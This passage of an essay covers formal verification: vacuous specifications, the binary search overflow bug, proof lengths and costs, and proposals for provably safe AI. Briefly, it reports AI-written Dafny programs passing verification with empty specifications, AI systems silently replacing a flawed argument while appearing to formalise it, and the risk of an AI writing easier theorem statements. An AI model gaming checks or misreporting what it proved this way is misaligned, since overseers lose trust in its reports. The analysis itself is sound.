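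Another of their examples is a secret function that removes duplicates from a list. The public theorem is that the result has no duplicates and contains the same values as the original. A function that also scrambled the order would satisfy the theorem, and a customer who can't see the code might not find out until it had scrambled a list whose order mattered.

Hiding the program as well makes it harder to connect the proof to the product. ZKUNSAT works with formulas about a program's behaviour, and someone has to show that they match the program. Luo and colleagues left open how to do this for a secret program. Laufer and colleagues suggest that customers could download the finished program together with a theorem about that exact file. Even then, a buyer needs to know which version the proof covers. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson point out in *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) that a proof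 from a zero-knowledge virtual machine is about the compiled program, so if the compiler translates the source code incorrectly, the proof can be valid but about a program the developer never intended.

A company that keeps its proof secret can still publish the formal statement, its definitions and a digital fingerprint of the program they describe. If the proof is small enough, it can now also publish evidence that the proof exists.

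## Proving the wrong statement

A company that announces an unwritten proof usually hasn't written down the theorem either. It offers a phrase such as "our search routine is correct" or "the chip is secure" (or, for an AI model, just "safe"), and the experts who accept the phrase may each have a different theorem in mind. Take a routine that looks for a value in a sorted list and reports its position. "Correct" could mean any of these:

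- if the routine reports a position, the value is there
- if the value is in the list, the routine finds it
- if the value occurs more than once, the routine reports the first occurrence
- the routine never crashes, however long the list is

An expert may have checked only the first two claims while a customer relies on the third. Given the list 2, 2, 2, a standard routine looks in the middle first and reports the second position, which makes the third claim false. In the earlier illustration, three independent approvals raised a buyer's belief in a derivation from 0.70 to 0.99. If only one of those experts checked the statement the buyer meant, that statement has one approval, and the buyer's belief should rise only to 0.88.

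The file for a machine-checked proof contains exactly one version of the statement, which everybody can read, so it is clear which statement was proved. That statement may still not be what anyone wanted, and rerunning the check won't reveal this.

### Binary search

Binary search is the standard way to search a sorted list. Two variables, low and high, mark the first and last positions where the value could still be. On each pass, the program does the following:

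1. If low is greater than high, it reports that the value isn't in the list.
2. Otherwise it calculates the midpoint, mid = (low + high)/2, rounded down.
3. If the item at mid is the value, it reports mid. If the item is too small, it sets low to mid + 1, and if the item is too large, it sets high to mid − 1.

The usual proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces this method back to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it on a small program. Here the invariant is that if the value is in the list at all, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, and because the list is sorted, step 3 keeps it true. The proof also needs the midpoint to lie in the range:

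if low ≤ high, then low ≤ (low + high)/2 ≤ high

So the program only reads real positions, and each pass rules out at least one of them. Eventually it finds the value or runs out of positions, in which case the value was never there.

In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley gave a proof that a binary search program was correct, and then tested the program. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program had a bug. Bloch, a former student of Bentley's, had written a version for Java's standard library that also had the bug, and nobody noticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

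The bug is in the calculation of the midpoint. As with Abs, the trouble is that Java's ordinary integers stop at 2,147,483,647. A sum that goes past this limit wraps round to a negative number, 4,294,967,296 below the true answer. Suppose a list has 1.5 billion items and the value is in the upper half. After the first pass, low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. The second pass goes like this:

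| | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| low + high | 2,249,999,999 | −2,044,967,297 |
| mid | 1,124,999,999 | −1,022,483,648 |

No list has an item at a negative position, so Java stops the program with an error. In C, the results are unpredictable.

Bloch said that the bug can appear in lists of 2³⁰ items or more, about a billion, but a list of exactly 2³⁰ items is safe. Its last position is 1,073,741,823, and twice that is 2,147,483,646, one less than the limit. So the textbook theorem holds for the Java program if we add the condition that the list has at most 2³⁰ items. In the 1980s hardly anyone would have thought to state that condition, since lists that long were inconceivable.

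Experts who approved Bentley's argument were right about the algorithm. A machine check might not have helped them, because a kernel would accept a proof about unbounded integers, which Dafny, for example, uses by default. If the system description had included 32-bit arithmetic, the attempt to prove low ≤ mid would have failed.

One repair is to calculate the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never goes above high. Bloch's post, which was about a mistaken assumption in computer arithmetic, also suggested a different repair for C that relied on another mistaken assumption, that signed sums always wrap round. The C standard doesn't guarantee this. Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out the mistake, and Bloch corrected the post in 2008.

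A Ruby programmer objected in *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* (2006) that the algorithm itself isn't broken. That's right. Ruby's integers grow as needed, so the same calculation is safe in Ruby but unsafe in Java. This makes the claim "binary search has a proof" harder to use, because a buyer has to ask which arithmetic the proof assumed.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that no choice of description could close this gap. His 1988 article *Program verification* accepts proofs about algorithms, which are logical structures, but rejects proofs about programs that run on machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

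1. A derivation shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises.
2. What a running program does is a physical event, which depends on circuits and a power supply as well as on code.
3. Premises about physical causes rest on observation, so they could be false.
4. Therefore no derivation can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". His article caused an uproar. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused him of misrepresenting the field, which it said had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The letter comes close to accepting his conclusion while denying that it matters. But the Viper chip was being advertised at about the same time, so some people were promoting proofs with more confidence than the letter suggests.

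A more useful reply is to put the assumptions about the machine into the theorem:

if the machine behaves as described, the program meets its specification

A derivation can establish that a system has a certain property if its description is accurate, and engineers can test the description. For binary search, the description might assume that adding two positive integers gives their exact sum. One test refutes this, since Java calculates 1,500,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 as −1,294,967,296. The engineers can then correct the description and check whether the proof still works.

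Testing can't fully confirm a description of a chip, as Fetzer would have pointed out. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit integers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. But a buyer deciding whether to rely on a chip rarely needs a guarantee. They need to know which assumptions are doubtful and how thoroughly people have tested them, and a written list of the assumptions lets them check both. Bentley assumed exact addition in his proof without saying so, and readers made the same assumption for twenty years.

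In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, the safety specialist Peter Ladkin (2019) took Fetzer to be claiming that program verification is impossible. His quicker answer was that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that a real program, running on real hardware, meets it. This refutes the bare claim of impossibility, but only with a specification that is useless because every program meets it.

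### Specifications that exclude too little

Worthless specifications also come about by accident. Suppose engineers want to verify this property of a chip:

if a request arrives, the chip answers within ten cycles

Suppose a formula states that whenever a request arrives, the chip answers within ten cycles. If a mistake in the system description means that no request ever arrives, the formula is true however the chip behaves. Engineers call such a result vacuous. To detect it, they can replace "the chip answers within ten cycles" with something false, such as 0 = 1, and repeat the check. If the formula still passes, the ten-cycle requirement had no effect on the original result.

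*Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Ilan Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware at IBM, with identifying the problem in 2001 and finding an efficient test for it, which is now a standard step in commercial tools for checking hardware. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes them as saying that about 20% of formulas were typically trivially valid in the first verification runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure is old and describes first attempts, before anyone had corrected them, but a proof that was never written out hasn't had even a first attempt.

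A specification can also be too weak without being empty. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya et al., 2021) compares two ways to specify that an operation only reads a block of memory. One picks an arbitrary position and requires its contents to be the same before and after. The other requires that nothing was written to the block. An operation that changed a byte and then restored it would meet the first requirement but not the second, which could matter if another program read the byte in between. Priya and colleagues found bugs in specifications and admitted that they didn't know what bugs remained.

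AI systems can now produce verified programs in bulk, which makes the problem easier to measure. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's published method to have the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny. The model made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of coding exercises. The researchers counted how many attempts Dafny's verifier accepted, how many of those had a postcondition (a formal statement of what the result must be), and how many had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

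| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten of the "verified" programs had no formal statement of what they should return. Dafny had still proved other things about them, such as that they finish. The programs also contained examples of correct results, but Dafny assumes these during verification and tests them only when the program runs.

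The last row of the table is based on whether a specification uses the specification file, so it doesn't measure how many specifications were worthless. A program that doubles a number may have the good postcondition "the result is 2x" and still fail this test because it doesn't use the file. A named definition that is always true would pass. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that the example in the published prompt had no postcondition, so the AI model was following instructions. They blame the way people report such results, not the method.

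Many of the programs were right anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts passed the ordinary tests. On LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 92.2% of attempts but only 55.2% passed the tests, so verification there was a poor guide to whether a program gave the right answers.

The second experiment used the researchers' own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't use the specification. This rule still allows weak definitions. For a program that should return the largest number in a list, a definition might require only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies that definition, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

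On one set of exercises, 1,080 programs had every component verified, but 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Some failures may have come from the translation into Rust, the language of the finished programs, or from mistakes in the tests, so not every failure necessarily reflects a bad specification.

The researchers then examined the 1,316 programs from the second set that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it on right and wrong answers, and they compared the specification's conditions on inputs with the intended ones. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed every check. The other 59% failed at least one, although the code seemed right and its proof was valid.

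### A false Goldbach

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set out to get a misleading theorem past Lean without cheating in the proof. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis's version is roughly this:

for every even number n ≥ 6, there are odd primes p and q such that (p + q) − n = 0

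In ordinary arithmetic this is the same claim. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 6 − 20 as 0. The formula therefore requires only that p + q is no larger than n, and the primes 3 and 3 always satisfy it.

All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which used no extra axioms and no altered definition of "prime". Comparator, which checks whether a proof matches a trusted statement, could not catch the problem either, because the trusted statement was itself misleading. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers and found that it gave the right sum for only one of them, 6.

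The kernels were all correct, since the formula they checked is true. But checking with six kernels instead of one gives no extra assurance that the formula matches Goldbach's words.

Karazoupis planted the flaw, so the experiment can't show how often such mistakes happen by accident. Lean users also know about this kind of subtraction and would probably spot it in a one-line statement. In a 2020 Lean community discussion, Bhavik Mehta mentioned making a Goldbach puzzle "as a bit of fun" about checking the statement you're trying to prove. Three years later somebody claimed in earnest to have proved the conjecture, and other community members pointed out that the code only stated it. Such mistakes are easy to catch when experts can read the whole statement in a minute.

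### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result involves a much longer argument. On 8 September 2026 the company released a manuscript of 166 pages and a Lean version, which, according to *From Solvers to Research*, took GPT-6 Astra a further 17 hours to write and verify. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the Lean code, describes two theorems. One is about fluids that fill all of space:

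for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever

The other is a similar theorem about flows that are periodic in space. Both theorems have Lean proofs and match two of the alternatives in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of its million-dollar problem.

Even so, many specialists wanted a different theorem. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most of them had been thinking about fluids with no external force. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that its method can't work without an external force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach using a force, replies that all known fluids are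 under some external force, so including one makes sense. A leading mathematician wrote the official statement in 2000, and specialists still wanted different things from it after having 26 years to study it.

In a separate complaint about the manuscript, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of it with the Lean code and found that the arguments differ. Lemma 8.6 in the manuscript uses limits on the size of the first m + 4 derivatives of an input function to limit the size of the first m derivatives of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs limits on the first m + 5 derivatives of the input, so it proves less. In the second example, the manuscript limits an effect of pressure by using one measure of the difference between two flows. The Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and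 derives its limit differently.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the formal theorem. Lean checked a complete proof that uses its own versions of these steps, and the functions involved are smooth, so they have as many derivatives as the proof needs. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They claim only that the code doesn't show the manuscript to be right, not that the manuscript is wrong. In DeDeo and Duede's terms, OpenAI has established the thin claim, that a derivation exists, but not the thick claim, that one follows the written argument.

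Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. An AI system that must revise its code until Lean accepts it tends to repair or replace a bad argument, so a reader who sees only that the code compiles may think the original argument was sound.

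A mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 but can control only four extra derivatives gets no support from the Lean theorem and has to rely on the manuscript, which Avigad and colleagues found mostly incomprehensible.

In a news item on El-Balad.com, Reed (2026) mentioned no reply from OpenAI. The phrase "Proof Error" in the headline goes further than Hansen, who told reporters that his team wasn't calling the written proof wrong or correct, and that both versions might well solve the problem. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but Lemma 8.6 is a counterexample if it includes every lemma.

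Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate all mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solution, and then states a simple fact about 1/(N + 1). If the equation always has a solution, N doesn't exist and there is nothing to translate. No algorithm can decide in every case whether N exists. An AI system could produce code that compiles even when N doesn't exist, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

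The theorem behind this argument is about the worst case. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can usually tell for the programs they write. The limit also applies to any human translator who follows a fixed procedure. The example is more useful as a warning that default values can make a meaningless definition look valid.

### Testing a specification

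Nobody can test a specification that exists only as a phrase, but a company can write out the full specification without writing the proof. For binary search, the specification takes a few lines. The first test of a specification is to look for a trivial program that satisfies it.

| What people want | What the specification requires | What also satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the value if it is there. | Any position it reports contains the value. | a program that always reports "not found" |
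| The program sorts a list. | The result is in ascending order. | a program that always returns an empty list |

| The server never reveals a password. | No message it sends contains the password. | a server that never sends anything |

Each of these gaps is easy to close with an added requirement once somebody has noticed it. The search must also report a position whenever the value is in the list, the sorted list must contain the same items as the original, and the server must answer legitimate requests.

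The next test is whether the specification excludes known bad behaviour. Engineers can put old bugs back into the program and check that the proof fails. They can also test the specification directly. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns formal specifications for Rust programs into runnable code and tries test cases on them. The cases should include right answers as well as wrong ones, since a specification that rejects every answer will pass any test made only of wrong ones. For binary search, the cases should include a list of 1.5 billion items, which would show whether the system description includes the limits of 32-bit integers.

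Someone must also have read every definition that the statement depends on, and a buyer should ask who. It helps if that person didn't write the definitions and can explain each one without reading the comments beside it. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. This is sensible when an AI system will search for the proof, because a system that also writes the statement could write one that is easier to prove.

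For an important product, two people can write the specification separately and then use a proof assistant to prove that their versions are equivalent. This takes far more work than reading the specification, but a failed attempt often shows exactly where the versions differ. Anyone who tried to derive p + q = n from Karazoupis's formula would have got stuck at n = 20, with p and q both equal to 3.

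## Derivations too long to write

An expert who reads an informal proof and says that somebody could formalise it may mean only that a derivation exists in logic, as a finite list of formulas of any length. Or the expert may mean that somebody could physically write the list with the matter and time available. A buyer is likely to hear a still stronger claim, that somebody could write it at an acceptable cost. Gödel's completeness theorem supports only the claim about logic, and some derivations that exist in logic are too long ever to be written.

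### An obvious conclusion with an impossible derivation

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example with five premises about a function f and a property D. Read as statements about positive whole numbers, they are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. 1 has D
5. if x has D, then x + 1 has D

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. An engineer might read "x has D" as "the program is still safe after x steps". Hardly anyone would doubt that if the program is safe after one step, and each further step keeps it safe, then it is safe after f(5, 5) steps.

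But premises 1 to 3 make f grow extremely fast:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

By premise 3, for example, f(4, 3) = f(3, f(4, 2)) = f(3, 4) = 65,536. A tower of twos is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of particles in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

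In first-order logic, the obvious derivation starts from premise 4 and applies premise 5 repeatedly to show that 2 has D, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). A cleverer derivation might skip many of these steps, but Boolos proved that every derivation in the standard first-order system he used has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is far more than Pelc's limit on what the whole universe could check. He called writing one "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

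In second-order logic, where "for every" can also range over sets of objects, the proof takes about a page:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set.
2. If a and b are in N, so is f(a, b). The proof is by induction on a and, for each a, by induction on b, using premises 1 to 3.
3. 5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N.
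4. By premises 4 and 5, the objects that have D form an inductive set. Everything in N therefore has D, including f(5, 5).

This argument doesn't require calculating f(5, 5). Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, split it into fourteen lemmas, and Isabelle quickly verified each of them. Adding first-order axioms about sets would also allow a short proof. The derivation becomes impossibly long only if it must start from the five premises alone and can't mention sets.

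An expert who accepts Boolos's argument is therefore right that a first-order derivation exists, but can't have been convinced by working through anything like it. Boolos concluded that standard first-order systems poorly describe how people recognise that one statement follows from others.

Less exotic inferences can also need surprisingly long derivations. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them must share a house. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) estimated that a first-order derivation of this without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, and considered that unfeasible in practice. But Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem come to about 520 million characters, if the average line has 40. A derivation of a few hundred million symbols is therefore now feasible, but no advance in computing will make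 it possible to write out Boolos's first-order derivation.

### Stronger systems, shorter proofs

Gödel noticed in 1936 that such gaps are unavoidable. His speed-up theorem compares arithmetic in a logic of one order with arithmetic in a logic of the next order up, which is stronger. For any rule a computer could follow to turn one length into a larger one, such as "multiply by a billion" or "build a tower of that many twos", infinitely many theorems have a proof in the stronger system whose length, even after the rule enlarges it, is less than that of the shortest proof in the weaker system.

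A related example uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of first-order axioms for whole numbers. Consider this sentence, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros:

Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

If the sentence had a short proof in Peano arithmetic, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove it false by checking that proof. The axioms would then contradict each other. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true and has no short proof. Peano arithmetic can still prove it by going through every short text and confirming that none is a proof of the sentence. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" makes a short proof possible, because the argument in this paragraph can then be used as the proof.

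An estimate of a derivation's length therefore means little without the name of the proof system. Even within one system, the length depends heavily on definitions and abbreviations.

### Four trillion symbols for the number 1

Bourbaki called the translation into formal language an exercise of patience. They defined the number 1 in a footnote to their 1956 volume on set theory, and Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, calculated the length of that definition with every abbreviation written out in full. The full version has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, not counting over a trillion links that show which symbols belong together.

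The cause is Bourbaki's way of writing "there is". They used a symbol τ to name some object that satisfies a condition R, if there is one. To write "there is a y such that R", they put this name in place of every y in R. But the name contains a copy of R. If R has L symbols and y occurs n times, the new formula has

L × (n + 1)

symbols. Mathias gives the example of a condition with 50 symbols in which x occurs twice and y five times. Adding "there is a y" brings it to 300 symbols, in which x now occurs 12 times. Adding "there is an x" then brings it to 3,900. Doing this in the opposite order gives only 2,400 symbols, although the two formulas mean the same.

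In 1956, Bourbaki had a special symbol for an ordered pair, and the full definition of 1 took about 4.5 trillion symbols, which would fit on a large hard disk at one byte per symbol. The 1970 edition defined ordered pairs in terms of sets instead, and the definition of 1 grew to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Yet Mathias also found a definition of 1 in Bourbaki's language with only 176 symbols.

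Experts guessed these lengths badly. Bourbaki suggested some tens of thousands of symbols, according to an abstract by Mathias in the email thread *The Bourbaki were a group of brilliant mathematicians* (John, 2023). Mathias at first claimed 2 × 10⁷³ symbols for the later edition. Solovay used a computer program to correct this figure in *Results* (Solovay, 1998), an email to Mathias. An expert who believes that a derivation exists may therefore have little idea how long it is.

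People rarely need to write everything out, because proof assistants store a definition once and refer to it by name. A company that claims an unwritten proof should therefore name its axioms and the definitions and theorems that the derivation may take from existing libraries.

### Lines per page

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created an early proof-checking language called Automath, noticed that formal versions of a careful textbook were longer than the original by a roughly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20. Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, named the ratio after him:

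de Bruijn factor = length of the formal text / length of the informal text

Wiedijk compressed both files before comparing them, so that spaces and long names would make little difference. For a textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, the compressed files were 155 and 42 kilobytes, a factor of 3.7. On a later web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, he listed values from 0.44 to 8.8 and suspected that people tend to choose texts that suit their system.

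The factor can be low when others have already formalised the background theory. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports a factor slightly below 1, partly because an earlier project had done this. It gives 4 as a more typical factor and describes 10 as not unusual.

The ratios for the giant AI-written derivations are far higher. The table counts lines of Lean per printed page, a cruder measure than Wiedijk's. The table includes the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced the formal version in November 2026.

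| Informal text | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | about 100,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 | 43.1 million | about 2,900 |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 | 16 million | about 2,100 |

Fermat's Last Theorem took about 35 times as many lines per page as the classification, probably mainly because Wiles could cite other people's theorems, including deep ones by Mazur, by Ribet, and by Langlands and Tunnell. Claude had to prove the cases of these theorems that the argument needs, along with anything they depend on that wasn't already in a Lean library. The classification's 15,000 pages, by contrast, come from hundreds of articles, so they include many of the results that the later articles cite.

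If Fermat's Last Theorem had also taken 2,900 lines per page, its 13 million lines would correspond to about 4,500 pages of mathematics. Wiles's 129 pages could plausibly rest on that much, though different AI systems wrote the two derivations, and about 2.5 million of the lines for Fermat are automatically generated boilerplate. The Stacks Project supports the explanation, since it was meant to be self-contained and to prove every theorem it states, and its ratio is close to the classification's.

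A single citation can add many lines to a formal proof. A Lean project on the odd order theorem, listed on Reservoir, follows books that state a 1963 result by Graham Higman but cite his paper for the proof. Formalising Higman's proof took about 65,000 lines, more than any other item in the project's library. *FormaTheoria* reports that only about 40,000 of the roughly 150,000 lines in the earlier Rocq version of the odd order theorem were for the theorem itself.

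Mario Carneiro, in a 2020 Lean community discussion, advised against counting such library work in the de Bruijn factor unless the informal text also contains it. By that rule, 100,000 lines per page isn't a de Bruijn factor. Chow (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, suggested treating a modern informal proof as including the computations it depends on, and pointed out that it may cite theorems with computations of their own. Carneiro's rule is better for comparing proof assistants. Chow's approach is better for someone who has to pay for a derivation, because they also have to pay for any prerequisite that nobody has formalised yet.

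Proofs about software have prerequisites too. Of the 20 person-years often quoted for the seL4 proof, only 11 went into verifying seL4 itself, according to microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025). Much of the rest went into libraries that other projects can reuse, such as one on fixed-size machine words. People wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand for 8,700 lines of C, or about 19 lines of proof for each line of code.

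That ratio may not hold for a larger product. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a study of seL4 and other large verification projects which suggests that proof length grows with the square of statement length. If so, a statement ten times as long would need a proof about a hundred times as long. An engineer who has seen one small component verified could easily underestimate the work needed to verify the whole product.

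### When a missing derivation counts against a claim

In 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours. Cook calls this a drop in cost of four orders of magnitude, but it compares hours of human work with elapsed hours, during which many processors may have been running.

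Reported prices make a better comparison, though they vary enormously:

- *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes two proofs that took about 2,000 lines and $140 each, with people reviewing the statements.
- Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, formalised a large part of a topology textbook with an AI subscription that cost about $100.
- *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) puts the cost of a graduate textbook at $100,000, which it says matches or undercuts a team of human experts. The work took a week.
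- Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model produces. At the $25 per million that the two Isabelle proofs cost, that would be $150,000, not counting input. Anthropic used an internal AI model, so this is only a rough guide.

In September 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity, that people no longer need to write Lean code because AI can generate it.

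As formalisation gets easier, a buyer can learn more from the absence of a derivation, although the informal argument itself is no better or worse. When writing a derivation took years, even true claims nearly always lacked one, so a missing derivation was almost no evidence against a claim. If writing one would now take a weekend, a buyer can reasonably wonder why nobody has done it.

Let w be the probability that, if a derivation exists, the buyer would have seen it by now. If no derivation exists, the buyer certainly won't have seen one, leaving aside kernel bugs. So after seeing none, the buyer should calculate

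new odds = old odds × (1 − w)

Suppose the buyer was 90% sure that a derivation exists, which means odds of 9.

| Probability w that the buyer would have seen it | Belief after seeing no derivation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |

Even at a low price, w is high only if somebody is likely to try, succeed and show the result to the buyer. If the probabilities of these three steps are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, w is only about 0.24, and the buyer's belief should fall from 0.90 to 0.87.

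OpenAI's release of 722 papers shows how easily a reader could make too much of a missing derivation. About 400 of the papers came without Lean code, although OpenAI plainly had the means to write it. It has withdrawn only three of those, fewer than 1%, though further checking may expose more mistakes. A reader who assumed that w was 0.9 would have cut a belief of 90% in each of these papers to 47%, which is far too pessimistic on the evidence so far. The code may be missing for an innocent reason, since according to Xena, OpenAI seems to have published before finishing some of the formalisations.

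Derivations may also go unwritten for other innocent reasons. The libraries may lack the definitions needed even to state the claim, as with the Hodge conjecture. Academics may also have little to gain. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *blow-up factor* (2018) complained that formalising a result usually does too little for someone's career or reputation. That excuse is weaker for a company that advertises its product as provably safe, since a derivation would help sell the product.

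A company may also have decided that a proof wasn't worth the money. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the bugs were expected to cost less than the proof, and that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. Leaving a proof unwritten for this reason isn't evidence against the derivation. But a buyer who would suffer from a failure has good reason to redo the calculation with their own losses and 2026 prices.

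Frequent changes to the product are a better excuse for not writing out a proof. According to Donaldson, the seL4 team needed about a person-year to redo its proofs after adding one feature. AI reduces the work of such repairs, but a company that updates its software every week may still reasonably wait for a stable version. If it does, it should say which version the informal argument covers.

Secrecy explains why a buyer can't see a derivation, but not why the company says nobody has written one. If the company has never written a formal specification, there is no definite theorem to derive.

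A failed attempt to find a derivation is stronger evidence against the claim than no attempt. Suppose an AI system finds a derivation for 80% of the provable statements of a similar kind, but fails on this one. The buyer's odds should fall from 9 to 1.8, which lowers the belief to 0.64. A second failure by the same system would lower it further, but probably by less, because the system may get stuck in the same place both times. The company should therefore say how many attempts it has made, with which systems, and where they got stuck. An attempt that got stuck because the library lacked a theorem is much weaker evidence against the claim than one that found an input on which the program fails.

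A buyer can remove some of the innocent reasons by offering to pay for an attempt, and can address secrecy concerns by having an outside firm run it under a confidentiality agreement. If the company accepts, the attempt may produce the derivation or find the flaw. If the company refuses and gives no other reason, the buyer should use a higher value of w.

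## Claims that an AI model could be proved safe

Someone who says that a search routine could be formally proved correct can usually give the algorithm and a short informal argument that it works. Since 2023, several well-known researchers have said that advanced AI could be proved safe, but nobody yet has an informal argument that such a system would be safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, wrote about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They argued that only proof can keep such a system under control, because however intelligent it becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". Their plan has three steps:

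1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a derivation showing that it meets a specification.
3. Build hardware that refuses to run anything else.

People would write the specifications with help from AI. A machine such as a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety. An organisation that wanted an AGI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons would write down those requirements and run only versions proved to meet them.

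Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a broader family of plans. They thought testing could never give enough assurance. Testers had spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings
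- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on how likely it is to fail

Dalrymple and colleagues graded the ways of building each part. The lowest grade for a world model means having none, and a high grade means having one formally verified as a sound simplification of physics. The top grade of specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

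### What the proof would be about

A proof of "safe AI" could be about the neural network itself, software that the network writes, or a gate that checks the network's outputs before they take effect.

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly meant software. They expected that powerful proof-carrying code would generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models looked "far too messy" to verify easily. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the Python code, so anyone who kept using the network would need another proof that it always gives the same answers as the code.

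Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are also about software, and they reveal nothing about how Claude itself will behave.

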